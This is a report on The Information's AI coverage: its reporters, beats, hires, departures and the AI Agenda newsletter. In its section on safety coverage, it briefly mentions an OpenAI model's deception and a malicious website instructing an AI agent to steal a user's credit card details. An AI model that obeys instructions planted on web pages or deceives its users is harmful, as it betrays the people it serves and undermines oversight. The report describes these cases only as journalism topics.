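# The Information's AI reporters and newsletters

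## The Information and how its AI desk grew

The Information is a subscription news site that reports on technology companies and the people who finance them. Jessica Lessin founded it in 2013 after covering Silicon Valley for The Wall Street Journal, and the author's note under her columns still lists her as editor in chief and chief executive. The company is based in San Francisco and claims 700,000 active readers. That figure comes from its recruiting copy, which Chris Roush (2026) reproduced in *The Information seeks a Google reporter* on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. The copy does not define "active", so the figure can't be read as a count of paying subscribers. Another of the company's job notices, *Reporter, Big Money and Tech*, describes the readers as founders, chief executives, investors, bankers and other executives. In a staff memo published by Talking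 Biz News, apparently from 2022, Lessin said that one third of subscribers worked in financial services.

The Information sells subscriptions, and most of its articles are behind a paywall. A visitor without an account usually sees a headline, a few opening lines and a discount offer. The menus on its home page also list group subscriptions for companies and a set of data tools called Pro, which include company org charts and databases of generative AI startups, AI chip makers and AI data centers. The Information also holds events, sells advertising under the heading "Brand Partnerships", and produces TITV, a daily live video show on which its reporters appear.

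A newsroom desk is a group of reporters and editors who share a subject. This report uses "AI desk" to mean the people at The Information who mainly cover AI. The outlet may have no formal unit of that name; its memos tend to refer to teams, beats and bureaus. A beat is the company or subject that an editor assigns a reporter to cover continuously. An exclusive, or scoop, is a story that an outlet says it is the first to report. An unnamed source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish, unlike a tipster whom even the reporter cannot identify. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, tagged "Exclusive" in its headline, reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy the security firm Trail of Bits. Its opening sentence attributes the news to "people familiar with the matter", without saying how many people there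 were or which side of the talks they were on.

### Before there was an AI post

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, The Information covered AI largely through beats it had created for other reasons. One reporter covered Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. Another, Kevin McLaughlin, covered cloud computing and enterprise software. His beat proved useful for covering AI because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centers, and executive editor Amir Efrati later said McLaughlin had been instrumental in the outlet's early coverage of the two companies' relationship.

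Efrati was the third. He had been executive editor since at least July 2022, when he and Lessin signed the memo in Roush's *Mandaro named ME at The Information* (2022). He also reported, and in 2026 Lessin still counted him among the newsroom's most prolific reporters and writers. The 2022 memo, about Laura Mandaro's promotion to managing editor for news and talent, shows what the outlet was building just before ChatGPT. Efrati and Lessin praised her for establishing a newsletter, database and events on the "creator economy", the business of people who earn a living by posting online, and called the package a key franchise.

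AI later got much the same package. In July 2023, The Information started AI Agenda, a subscriber newsletter that its *AI Agenda* page describes as Stephanie Palazzolo's coverage of AI technology, startups and people. Unlike the three earlier positions, hers was built around AI alone. The AI databases now on the home page are the second part of the pattern.

### The 2024 hires and the "AI Huddle"

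In the autumn of 2024 Efrati, by then co-executive editor (one of two who run the newsroom under Lessin), announced the next three hires in a memo that Talking Biz News printed in full. McLaughlin would return on October 28 as a senior reporter on enterprise technology, AI and the cloud. Sri Muppidi, from Business Insider, would start on November 4 and cover venture capital and startups. Catherine Perloff, from Adweek, would start on November 11 and cover the overlap of media, advertising and AI.

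These three posts were only loosely new AI jobs. McLaughlin was returning to a subject he had covered from 2016 to 2023, and he had been texting tips to former colleagues in the meantime. AI was one of three parts of Perloff's job. Muppidi's job description did not mention AI, but her role became the most central of the three to AI coverage. Roush (2025), in *Muppidi to cover OpenAI for The Information*, reported that August that she was becoming a beat reporter on OpenAI and Anthropic on the strength of her stories about the two companies' finances. The outlet had not hired her for the AI desk, but venture capital had been flowing to a handful of AI companies, and covering that money led her there.

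In the same memo, Efrati recalled in passing that McLaughlin, just before he left in the summer of 2023, had told "our AI Huddle crew" that relations between the chipmaker Nvidia and its biggest customers were about to get a lot more complicated. Efrati was writing to staff and didn't explain the term. It most likely refers to a regular internal meeting where reporters from several beats compared notes on AI, since McLaughlin covered cloud companies and was talking about chips. But Efrati didn't mention its members, schedule or editor, and one aside is too little evidence for anything more definite.

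The newsroom had a group with "AI" in its name by the summer of 2023, around the time AI Agenda began and more than a year before the three hires. If the meeting was what it sounds like, reporters were already coordinating on AI when very few of them had AI in their job descriptions.

### Posts and vacancies in 2026

In March 2026 The Information also expanded its editing staff, hiring Jason Dean as San Francisco bureau chief. Lessin told staff in a memo, reprinted in Roush's *The Information hires Dean as San Francisco bureau chief* (2026), that Dean would start on March 30 and help lead reporters covering some of the biggest technology companies. Dean came from The Washington Post and had earlier run global technology coverage at The Wall Street Journal for nearly a decade. His title doesn't mention AI, but the job matters to the AI desk because OpenAI and Anthropic are both San Francisco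 companies, and Lessin gave the newsroom's expansion there as the reason for the job.

Two advertisements followed in September. The first, on September 6, sought a Google reporter with at least two years' experience in business or technology journalism. The new hire would be expected to publish within a month and, within six months, to produce stories that competitors follow. The second sought a reporter to "own coverage" of OpenAI and work alongside Palazzolo. According to Roush (2026), in *The Information seeks an OpenAI reporter*, the outlet posted it on September 30 and did not require a background in technology; applicants could come from politics, sports or national security if they could win the trust of hard-to-reach sources. The outlet cited OpenAI's preparations for a possible stock market listing and a shake-up among its executives as reasons for the search, so the job was at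 least as much about money and power as about research.

Either advertisement could have been for a replacement rather than a new post. Roush's *The Information's Woo moves to the OpenAI beat* (2026) reports that Erin Woo, the Google reporter, made OpenAI her primary beat in June, so the September search for a Google reporter looks like a search for her successor. The OpenAI advertisement came less than four months after Woo took that beat, and it doesn't indicate whether the outlet wanted a second reporter or a replacement. Talking Biz News reported that by mid-October the outlet had moved Jemima McEvoy from its Weekend section to OpenAI. The outlet had by then assigned three reporters to OpenAI in about fourteen months, not counting Palazzolo.

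Other beats shifted in the same way. Grace Kay, who covered Elon Musk's companies, left for The New York Times, and Aaron Tilley moved from the Apple beat to replace her. The outlet then advertised for an Apple reporter, an opening that resulted from Kay's departure rather than from expansion.

Many people left The Information that autumn, including several on or near the AI desk. Miles Kruppa, who covered big investors in AI, including private equity and sovereign wealth funds, went to The Economist, as Roush (2026) noted in September in *The Economist hires Kruppa as tech correspondent*. Cory Weinberg had been at The Information for more than a decade, but had covered Anthropic only since June when The New York Times hired him to cover the same company. On October 20, Lachlan Cartwright of the media newsletter Breaker published *The Information Brain Drain*. According to Talking Biz News's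 summary of the article, current and former staff said that Lessin pressed employees to imitate "tech bro" culture, and several described journalists there as always looking for other jobs. These sources are unnamed, and some probably had grievances. But the departures themselves are on record, and they hurt a desk that relies on sources, because a reporter's contacts tend to leave with the reporter.

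At least one autumn hire looks like an addition. The outlet recruited Claudia Chong from S-RM, a risk advisory firm, to cover AI and data centers in China, and possibly chip smuggling. Lessin has long invested in that coverage. In a podcast interview that September, she traced it to a trip to China ten years earlier and said her reporters there had been the first to report on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer.

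The memos and job notices name individuals and beats, but none gives a dated count of AI reporters. The closest figure is for the entire editorial staff, which Lessin expected to reach 24 with the hires she announced in Roush's *The Information hires NY Times' Wingfield, WSJ's Ma* (2018). That figure is too old and too broad to support an estimate of the AI desk's size today.

### The October 2026 reshuffle

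Lessin promoted Nick Wingfield, one of the two people in that 2018 headline, to co-executive editor on October 15, 2026, according to Katz (2026) in *The Information Promotes Nick Wingfield to Co-Executive Editor*. Wingfield had joined from The New York Times as a senior editor in Seattle and had spent the previous five years as features editor. He replaced Martin Peers, who became editor-at-large to expand the outlet's newsletters. Peers had also written the Briefing, a nightly newsletter, while he was co-executive editor, according to his staff profile, The Information's *Martin Peers*. Lessin made Abe Brown features editor and Meredith Mazzilli finance editor at the same time. Katz connected the changes with plans to add reporters and areas of coverage.

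Efrati is the editor with the longest connection to the AI coverage. His staff profile, The Information's *Amir Efrati*, lists him as co-executive editor and credits him with helping to launch the site in 2013, but it predates the reshuffle. He almost certainly still holds the title. Wingfield's new title implies a shared job, and he replaced Peers, so Efrati is the obvious person to share it with him. This is an inference from the other two editors' moves, not from a statement of Efrati's position made after October 15.

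### Where the money is growing

*The Information's Lessin explains its growth* (Roush, 2026) summarises the September podcast interview, in which Lessin said that revenue and profit had each risen 30 percent in the first half of the year, after overall growth in the "high 20s" in 2025. The growth came from advertising and sponsorships. Subscriptions were holding up, but she called them "definitely the harder part of the business". These percentages come from the company's founder, and the summary gives no dollar amounts, so they show that the business is growing but not how large it is. Newsletters are an obvious place to sell sponsorship, which may be part of why the company assigned Peers, a senior editor, to them, although that link appears in neither Lessin's remarks nor Katz's account of the reshuffle.

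AI companies have a great deal of money to spend on reaching the founders, investors and executives whom The Information describes as its readers. If some of these companies sponsor its events or newsletters, the AI desk is covering its employer's customers. A reader would want to know that, although it would not by itself discredit a story, since plenty of newspapers report critically on their advertisers.

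The Information's home page lists "Partner Content" under its own heading, apart from the news sections, and describes it as the product of "partner collaborations". This is some disclosure, but it does not establish how the outlet labels sponsors in newsletters or at events, or whether an article about a company mentions that the company advertises. Neither the home page nor Lessin's growth figures identify any advertisers. It is therefore unclear whether they include OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI lab (a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable models). Finding out would require the sponsor credits on individual newsletter editions and event programmes.

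## The reporters and what each covers

The Information divides its AI coverage mainly by company. One reporter covers OpenAI, another Nvidia and another Meta, while others cover parts of the industry such as cloud computing, enterprise software (the programs that companies buy for their staff) or data center financing. Palazzolo's work on AI Agenda covers all of these areas.

Reporters change beats often, so any list of who covers what needs a date. The most complete one is The Information's staff page from around April 2026. It lists most people only as "Reporter" and omits Grace Kay, who was covering Elon Musk's companies at the time. The page is good evidence that the people it names worked there that spring, but others may have worked there too.

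### Amir Efrati

Efrati spent nine years at The Wall Street Journal, where he covered technology, health and criminal justice and was the first to report the arrest of the fraudster Bernie Madoff. He left in 2013 to help launch The Information, where he reported on Uber's corporate missteps and on the dangers and limits of self-driving cars at Tesla, Uber, Waymo and Cruise. According to his profile at The Information, that work won awards from SABEW, a society of business journalists, every year from 2017 to 2020. The self-driving stories were also AI reporting, since these companies were selling machine-learning systems and had an incentive to play down what the systems couldn't do.

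He has kept reporting while running the newsroom. In mid-2025 he wrote several editions of AI Agenda, including one on the combined revenue of "AI native" startups, and he and Palazzolo wrote about how the executive Fidji Simo would fill gaps in Sam Altman's management of OpenAI. That October he and Aaron Holmes wrote *Why Microsoft Let OpenAI Play the Field*.

Efrati also introduces many of the new hires to the staff, so he helps build the AI desk, edits it and competes with its reporters for stories. An editor with his own contacts at OpenAI or Microsoft can check a reporter's tip before it runs. But his own stories need someone equally senior to challenge them, and a byline doesn't show who did. He kept his title through the October reshuffle. A subscription page at The Information that already lists Martin Peers as editor-at-large still lists Efrati as co-executive editor.

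### Stephanie Palazzolo

Before becoming a reporter, Palazzolo spent two years as a technology banker at Morgan Stanley, where she helped the bank win initial public offerings and worked on the offering documents. She then moved to Insider (now Business Insider), where she covered startups building large language models and text-to-video software. Efrati told staff about her hiring in a memo that Talking Biz News published, and she started at The Information in New York on July 17, 2023.

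The memo is a fair guide to what Efrati wanted from her. He picked out her stories on the venture firm Sequoia Capital's abrupt shift towards AI startups, and on falling AI doctoral enrolment at some well-known universities as companies hired away computer science graduates. He also mentioned her reporting on "round-tripping", in which a cloud provider such as Google or Microsoft funds a startup that is also its customer. These stories are all about money or people, and a former banker has an advantage with those about money, because someone who has drafted offering documents knows which figures are missing when a company describes its finances in flattering terms.

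Her beat was broad at first. *Stephanie Palazzolo, The Information* (June 2024), an episode of the podcast Coffee with Journalist, described it as AI startups, venture capitalists, tech giants and research. She still covers all of them, but a large part of her reporting has been about OpenAI. As of March 2026, her staff profile, The Information's *Stephanie Palazzolo*, listed a story on the departure of Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's paper on the first GPT model. The September 2026 advertisement for a colleague to cover OpenAI is recent evidence that she is still in the job.

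Rocket Drew has often worked with Palazzolo. He joined in August 2024 as the outlet's first fellow under the Tarbell Fellowship for AI Journalism, an outside programme that sponsored his position. In spring 2025, The Information announced that he would stay for another year from April, covering AI and particularly robotics. Around September 2025, he and Palazzolo wrote AI Agenda pieces on a robotic-arm company's funding talks and on *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. His extension should have ended in April 2026. The staff page from about that time lists him without a title, so his position since then is uncertain.

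### Jon Victor

Victor has worked at The Information twice. He covered cryptocurrency from New York from June 2018 until September 2019, when he left to take time off and return to school (Roush, 2019, *Crypto reporter Victor departs The Information*). He later reported for The Canadian Press and for The Logic, where he covered banking and payments. In August 2022, Roush reported in *The Information hires Victor to cover Alphabet* that he would return in October, based in San Francisco. He took over the Google beat about a month before ChatGPT's release made Google's AI plans one of the main stories in technology.

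Victor moved to enterprise AI on July 30, 2024. Roush (2024), in *The Information taps Victor to cover enterprise AI*, gave Oracle and Salesforce as examples of the companies on the new beat. An enterprise AI reporter follows one kind of product across many sellers, while a Google reporter follows one company across many products. Much of the work on enterprise AI is finding out whether customers are paying for it.

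The move probably had to do with a new editor, Nathaniel Popper, who had started less than two weeks earlier as bureau chief for AI and enterprise coverage (Roush, 2024, *The Information hires Popper to lead AI and enterprise coverage*). Popper is a former New York Times reporter and the author of two books on finance. His bureau is the closest thing to a formal AI desk in the outlet's announcements, though it also covered business software. He is not listed on the April 2026 staff page.

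The staff page doesn't list Jon Victor either. HumanX's *Jon Victor*, a profile from the AI conference's 2025 event, describes him as covering enterprise software and AI for The Information. The staff page does list Holmes, Erin Woo and Anissa Gardizy, who joined at around the same time, so Victor had more likely than not left by the spring of 2026. This is a guess, because the list is incomplete, and a recent byline would overturn it.

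### Software, clouds and chips

Holmes's beat is the closest to Victor's. His profile at The Information lists his focus as enterprise technology and cybersecurity, but none of the five articles at the top of the page is about security. The five include an account of who holds power at the German software company SAP, a piece on why flat pricing for AI agents won't last, and the August 2025 news that the chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting business, was stepping down. In practice, he covers large software companies' efforts to sell AI and often writes about Microsoft.

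Kevin McLaughlin covers the same companies and has a longer history with them. In the memo on his return, which Talking Biz News reproduced, Efrati credited McLaughlin's reporting with forcing out the chief executive of DataRobot, an AI software company, and recalled his stories about faulty products and data center practices at cloud providers. McLaughlin and Aaron Tilley also wrote an early account of how Apple mishandled its Siri assistant. Both Holmes and McLaughlin were on the staff page in April 2026. Laura Bratton had joined them two months earlier to cover AI applications and enterprise software, according to Roush (2026), in *The Information hires Bratton as a reporter*. Her job overlaps with Victor's old one, which is consistent with his having left.

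Gardizy covered the companies that rent out computing power. Efrati hired her from The Boston Globe in February 2023 to report on Amazon Web Services and its competitors, and his memo, printed in Roush's *The Information hires Gardizy to cover cloud providers* (2023), cited ChatGPT as a reason they mattered. Her beat later grew to include Nvidia and data center developers, according to her updated profile at The Information. One of her stories reported that Nvidia wanted to know who its customers' customers were. She left for The Wall Street Journal, a move Roush (2026) reported on June 11 in *WSJ hires The Information's Gardizy*. She was due to start there on July 6 on nearly the same beat, covering cloud computing and AI infrastructure.

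Dakin Campbell, formerly chief finance correspondent at Business Insider, joined to cover the financing of that infrastructure, including how banks, funds and pensions put money into AI chips and projects and who bears the loss when a deal fails. Roush (2026) announced the hire on May 28 in *The Information hires Campbell to cover money behind AI*. Few general technology newsrooms would make this a separate beat, but it suits an outlet with so many subscribers in finance.

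### The reporters in Asia

Jing Yang, the Asia bureau chief, runs coverage of the region from Hong Kong. The best-known reporter there was Wayne Ma, who joined in 2018 after a decade of reporting from Asia for The Wall Street Journal and its sister newswire. He was chief reporter on Apple and later on Nvidia. The Information's list of his stories from autumn 2025 includes one on Anthropic's plan for an office in India and another, written with Qianer Liu, on Apple's rush to make more of its cheaper iPhone 17. Asia matters to an AI desk because much of the hardware comes from factories there, and a supplier may hear about a new device long before the public does.

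Ma left in the spring of 2026 to become an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Roush (2026) reported the move on March 21 in *Ma departing The Information for research position*. Six weeks later, Efrati told staff in a memo that Phoebe Liu of Forbes would lead the Nvidia coverage from June 1. The memo, which Roush (2026) printed in *The Information hires Liu to cover Nvidia*, mentions her work on the cloud company CoreWeave and the chip startup Groq. She moved to San Francisco for the job, so the outlet's lead Nvidia reporter is now near the company's headquarters and customers, whereas Ma had been closer to its suppliers. Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa, both on the April staff page, have shared bylines with Ma on hardware stories and could make up for some of that loss.

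### One reporter, one lab

The Information assigned reporters to single companies long before it did so with AI labs. Cory Weinberg joined in December 2015 to cover Facebook, according to Roush (2015) in *The Information hires Facebook reporter*. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still has its own reporter, Jyoti Mann, whose hiring Roush (2026) reported in *The Information hires Mann to cover Meta*. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic became rich and complicated enough to warrant their own reporters too.

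In August 2025, Sri Muppidi began covering both OpenAI and Anthropic. Roush noted at the time that she had spent four years as an investor before turning to journalism. In June 2026, The Information assigned OpenAI to Woo and Anthropic to Weinberg. Muppidi's role since then is unclear, though she may have kept part of the beat.

Woo had covered social media and then Google. Her profile at The Information from that period includes her November 2025 edition of AI Agenda on the launch of Google's Gemini 3. She covered OpenAI for about two months before The Wall Street Journal hired her to cover Google again. *WSJ hires Woo to cover Google* (Roush, 2026) dates the move to August 10. The September advertisement for an OpenAI reporter therefore looks like a search for her replacement, and Jemima McEvoy filled at least part of the gap in October.

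Weinberg covered finance before he covered Anthropic. In April 2026 The Information's *Cory Weinberg* described him as the deputy bureau chief responsible for finance coverage, and he had earlier reported on initial public offerings. By August his profile at The Information listed Anthropic as his focus, with the same job title. His stories that summer included an exclusive on an unusual plan for employees to sell stock after Anthropic goes public, and a report on the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to the trust that helps choose the company's board. He had left by late October. Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team* names him and Kay as the hires.

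| Company | Reporters named to the beat | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Muppidi from August 2025; Woo from June to August 2026; McEvoy from October | McEvoy, with Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | Muppidi from August 2025; Weinberg from June to October 2026 | Weinberg's successor unclear |
| Google | Victor from October 2022 to July 2024; later Woo, until June 2026 | Vacancy advertised in September |
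| Nvidia | Ma until spring 2026; Phoebe Liu from June | Phoebe Liu |
| Meta | Mann from early 2026 | Mann |

A reporter on a beat this narrow mainly gains familiarity with the company. Someone who calls its employees, investors and former staff every week learns who would know about a given decision, and can check one person's account with another. The reporter also knows the company's earlier plans and figures, which makes changes easier to spot. For example, a February 20, 2026 story by Muppidi and Palazzolo in The Information's *Exclusive* archive covers OpenAI raising its revenue forecasts while predicting $111 billion more in cash burn through 2030. Reporters who knew the old forecast could see that both expected income and expected spending had gone up. Similarly, only a person already following Anthropic's route to the stock market would be likely to recognise the employee sale plan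 in Weinberg's story as unusual.

A narrow beat also makes a reporter dependent on a few sources. A reporter who covers ten companies can lose one source and write about another company, but a reporter who covers only Anthropic and loses the two people willing to talk has very little left to report. That gives sources leverage. An investor who wants a higher valuation, or an executive in a feud, can offer a steady supply of true but selective material, and the reporter has a reason not to upset them. None of the personnel moves is evidence that this has happened at The Information.

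The outlet depends on the reporters in turn. Woo covered OpenAI for about two months and Weinberg covered Anthropic for about four, which is hardly long enough to build the sources that justify such a beat. Rival papers want much the same knowledge. In August 2026 The New York Times advertised for a correspondent on OpenAI and Anthropic and required proven success in cultivating sources, as Roush (2026) reported in *NY Times seeks biz reporter to cover AI*. Two months later the Times hired Weinberg to cover Anthropic. Gardizy and Kay also kept their subjects when they changed employers, and Woo went back to one she had covered before. In each case a competitor now benefits from what the reporter learned at The Information's expense.

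### Shared bylines

Shared bylines offset some of this, because they put a second reporter with other contacts on the story. Palazzolo and Woo wrote *Altman Memo Forecasts 'Rough Vibes' Due to Resurgent Google* in November 2025, when Woo was still covering Google. The memo came from the chief executive of OpenAI, which Palazzolo covered. Woo's daily coverage of Google put her in a good position to judge whether its recovery was as serious as Altman was telling his staff.

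*How Jensen Huang is Using Nvidia Cash to Rule the AI Economy*, from the same autumn, needed more people because Nvidia's chief executive was putting money into companies across the industry, and no single beat covered them all. The byline lists Gardizy, who covered cloud providers and data centers; Ma and Qianer Liu, who knew the hardware; and Nick Wingfield, then features editor.

*OpenAI Raids Apple for Hardware Talent, Manufacturing Partners* carried the bylines of Ma, Tilley, Qianer Liu and Osawa. Tilley covered Apple from California, and Ma had long covered it from Hong Kong. None of the four had OpenAI as a beat. The outlet seems to have learned of OpenAI's plans from people at Apple and at the suppliers OpenAI approached, who owed OpenAI no particular loyalty. This is an inference from the names and the headline, since a byline doesn't show which reporter brought which source. If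 it is right, a reporter assigned only to OpenAI would have been badly placed to get the story.

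## AI Agenda and the other AI newsletters

The first edition of AI Agenda came out on Monday, July 24, 2023, a week after Palazzolo started work. Its headline was *Pressure Grows on OpenAI to Respond to Meta's Challenge*, probably a reference to Llama 2, the language model that Meta had begun giving away six days earlier. In the introduction, The Information promised to "cut through the noise on a daily basis".

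The "daily newsletter" in Palazzolo's staff profile comes out four mornings a week. From March 16 to April 16, 2026, The Information published an edition every Monday to Thursday, usually at 7 a.m. Pacific time. The schedule was similar in 2023, when Palazzolo counted 88 issues so far in the year's last edition. Four a week would have produced 92 by then.

In April 2026, The Information listed AI Agenda as a subscriber-only newsletter published four times a week, with a 14-day free trial. A later copy of the newsletter's archive gives the same schedule and lists Palazzolo as the author. The archive has 31 pages of up to 20 editions each, or about 600 editions in all. Palazzolo was still writing the newsletter on September 24, 2026, the day after its annual conference, and no later announcement names a successor.

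### What an edition contains

The first edition illustrates the format. It opens with a photograph of Meta's headquarters and Palazzolo's byline and email address. In the introduction, she says she plans to cover how AI is changing health care, law and education, what is happening inside key companies, and what researchers are working on. She also promises scoops on deals and people, and tells readers to scroll down for a new one. The edition therefore had at least three parts: the introduction, the column on Meta and OpenAI, and the scoop. Non-subscribers can read only the introduction.

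Later editions dropped the introduction but often open with a note on other news. On March 25, 2026, Lessin, Efrati and Erin Woo first reminded readers of the outlet's scoop from the day before, about a reorganisation at OpenAI, a new model called "Spud" and the closure of the Sora video app, and pointed them to its updated OpenAI org chart. They then turned to their column, on Apple's ability to "distill" Google's Gemini, that is, train a smaller model on Gemini's outputs. Other editions have a second item, usually marked by a semicolon in the headline.

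Unlike a news article, which normally leads with a new fact and its source, an AI Agenda column can start from a fact readers already know and give the reporter's opinion of it. In February 2024, for example, Palazzolo and Jon Victor read developers' early reviews of Gemini Ultra and concluded that Google was "going to be just fine". Other columns follow up the outlet's own stories. That June, after a report on OpenAI's revenue, Palazzolo took up two questions readers kept asking: how much came from ChatGPT subscriptions rather than developers, and what OpenAI spent on computing. Both columns are in The Information's archive.

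Some editions break news. In April 2025, Rocket Drew reported in a regular AI Agenda column that Anthropic had made its first investment in another startup, putting $1 million into Goodfire, which helps developers understand the inner workings of their models. He cited one person with direct knowledge of the investment. Attribution can be looser than in a news article. On December 9, 2024, Palazzolo wrote "I'm hearing" that an updated Sora was coming that week, and OpenAI released it the same day. Readers who want to cite an edition have to check, for each sentence, whether the reporter is breaking news, repeating it or commenting on it.

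The newsletter also shares its name with a conference, AI Agenda Live, which the outlet held in New York on September 30, 2025 and in San Francisco on September 23, 2026. The Information's *AI Agenda Live SF 2026* lists Palazzolo and Efrati as hosts and executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia among the speakers. Palazzolo wrote up the discussions for the newsletter the next morning in *What I Learned From AI Agenda Live*. The conference gives subscribers on-the-record remarks from people who are hard to reach. It also means that the outlet needs favours from companies its reporters are supposed to scrutinise, though executives have plenty of reasons to accept an invitation whatever the coverage is like.

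### Who writes it, and about what

The table sorts 170 editions from nine stretches of the archive by main subject, as judged from their headlines and opening lines. "Labs" includes the AI products of large technology companies and the labs' fundraising. "Chips" includes data centers and companies that rent out computing power. "Research and use" covers how people build, test and use AI. Four year-end reviews fit none of the columns, so two rows add up to less than their totals.

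| Dates | Editions | With Palazzolo's byline (alone) | Labs | Startups and funding | Research and use | Chips | Safety, policy and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 20, 2023–Jan 29, 2024 | 20 | 14 (13) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Feb 7–Mar 13, 2024 | 20 | 16 (11) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Jun 12–Jul 18, 2024 | 20 | 12 (10) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Nov 11–Dec 12, 2024 | 19 | 8 (6) | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
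| Dec 16, 2024–Jan 22, 2025 | 20 | 16 (14) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mar 26–Apr 29, 2025 | 20 | 11 (10) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sep 18–Oct 22, 2025 | 20 | 11 (8) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Oct 23–Nov 11, 2025 | 11 | 7 (6) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mar 16–Apr 16, 2026 | 20 | 10 (9) | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **170** | **105 (87)** | **63** | **44** | **28** | **19** | **12** |

The sample is small, covering a little over a quarter of the newsletter's run, and its editions are clustered. Sorting by headlines and summaries is also imprecise, and another reader would put some editions in a different column. Differences of two or three between rows are not meaningful.

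The authorship figures are firmer because they come from the bylines. Palazzolo wrote about half the editions alone and had a byline on 62 percent. Her share fell, though not steadily, from 30 of the first 40 editions to 10 of 20 in spring 2026. Drew is second, with 21 editions. Kalley Huang, who covered Meta, told readers in February 2024 that she would contribute regularly, and beat reporters such as Anissa Gardizy and Juro Osawa wrote about their own subjects. Two editions from April 2025 have no name in the byline. The heading "By Stephanie Palazzolo" on the newsletter's page therefore doesn't reliably show who wrote a given edition.

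AI Agenda is mostly about companies, with labs and startups accounting for 107 of the 170 editions. It also covers research. In an October 2025 edition, Palazzolo asked how realistic OpenAI's 2028 timeline for automating AI research was.

Only 12 editions were mainly about safety, policy or law, and most of those concerned courts, regulators or governments. The clearest exception is Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The Information published it on October 2, 2025, three days after California's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

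The count understates the interest in safety, because the subject often comes up inside a business story. The Goodfire story is about funding, but the company makes a tool for understanding models. In December 2024 The Information ran a headline that listed OpenAI's software suppliers first and "o1's Deception", about an OpenAI model, second. A month later Palazzolo explained why OpenAI had been slow to launch agents by describing how a malicious website could instruct one to steal a user's credit card details. AI Agenda covers safety mostly where it affects a product or a deal.

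### The related newsletters

In April 2026 The Information listed more than a dozen newsletters. Besides AI Agenda, five matter for AI:

| Newsletter | Authors listed in April 2026 | Frequency and access | Main question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied AI | Staff | Twice a week, free by email | How are businesses using AI, and does it pay? |
| AI Infrastructure | Gardizy and Ann Davis Vaughan | Mondays, subscribers only | Who is building the data centers, and where will the power come from? |
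| The Information Finance | Ken Brown | Wednesdays, subscribers only | Who is funding AI, and on what terms? |
| Dealmaker | Staff, with Cory Weinberg and Katie Roof | Twice a week | Which startups are raising money, and at what price? |
| The Briefing | Martin Peers, Lessin and the team | Five times a week | What does the day's news mean for the big companies? |

The authors column is already out of date, since Gardizy, Weinberg and Peers have all changed jobs.

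The list gives no starting dates. Applied AI was running by August 7, 2025, the date of an edition on GPT-5 in an unofficial index of The Information's emails. A reader appears to have compiled the index, and its summaries look machine-written. AI Infrastructure existed by April 2026. Both are probably newer than AI Agenda, because The Information introduced AI Agenda as its new newsletter on artificial intelligence, which suggests that it had no others on the subject at the time.

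Applied AI differs most from AI Agenda because it takes the customer's side. According to the index, an edition from August 2025 disputed Sam Altman's claim that AI would soon be "too cheap to meter". Prices for the best models had not fallen, and AI agents were using far more text per task, so companies such as Cursor and Replit had raised their own prices. Bret Taylor, head of the AI company Sierra, countered that the cost hardly matters if an agent is far cheaper than a person.

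The other newsletters often cover the same company from another angle. In September 2025, Dealmaker charted who would own OpenAI after its restructuring, while Efrati used the Briefing to work out why Microsoft and OpenAI had published a vague, non-binding statement about their negotiations. Neither piece appeared in AI Agenda, though a reader interested in OpenAI would want both.

The newsletters both promote TITV and draw on it. In an emailed Briefing, apparently from late 2025, The Information promoted an episode in which Palazzolo discussed a forthcoming OpenAI model called Garlic. The same email carried an advertisement headed "A message from Adobe", so the outlet labels at least some newsletter sponsors. In August 2025, Peers built a Briefing column on remarks that two chief executives had made on the show. The AI databases let reporters put one company's news in context. When the startup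 Mercor passed $100 million in annualized revenue, Palazzolo could use the Generative AI Database to report that at least 15 such startups had reached that level. By September 2026 the data tools also included an "AI Inflection Index".

### Outside the paywall

One promotion in the archive offers two years of The Information at $299 a year, a modest expense for an investment firm but a lot for a student or casual reader. The free newsletters are of limited help, because many are short teasers for paywalled articles. The outlet also uses AI Agenda to sell subscriptions. In September 2026, The Information's home page advertised an edition about the finance startups Rogo and Hebbia next to an offer of 25 percent off to "unlock this story".

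Many people therefore know this reporting only from headlines, teasers and other people's summaries. A headline is enough when the news is a single number, such as OpenAI reaching $12 billion in annualized revenue, but not when the news is an argument. The headline of Drew's xAI edition makes a serious accusation, but the free text covers only the new California law and xAI's release of a Grok model soon after publishing its safety policy in August. Any explanation of which commitment xAI broke, and any reply from the company, would have to be in the paid text, so someone who repeats the accusation from the headline can't defend it.

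Summaries of the newsletter can introduce errors. Sumability's *Pressure Grows on OpenAI to Respond to Meta’s Challenge* (2023), an automated summary of the first AI Agenda edition, has five bullet points, all about the newsletter's aims. None mentions the contest between Meta and OpenAI in the headline. The software almost certainly processed only the free introduction and treated it as the whole article, but the summary includes no warning about this. The unofficial index of emails has a smaller error. It lists a September 18, 2025 piece on the difficulty of teaching OpenAI's models new things under AI Agenda, but the newsletter's archive has a different edition for that day, by Drew, on Amazon's smart glasses.

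A journalist at another outlet who has read the full article will usually do better than that, but even careful summaries tend to omit details such as how many people confirmed a figure, whether it was a forecast or a result, and whether the company commented. A reader without a subscription can find some of these details in the article's free opening, which shows the byline, the date and sometimes the sourcing. Comparing two independently written summaries can also help, though they still count as one source if both rely on the same Information article.

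## How the desk's exclusives are sourced and how they have held up

### From a tip to a story

An exclusive usually begins with someone who knows something they aren't supposed to talk about. The Information has a web page for sending tips, and its profile of Palazzolo lists email, Twitter message, Signal and Telegram as ways for readers to reach her. A source can use any of these from a personal phone, which keeps the conversation off their employer's systems.

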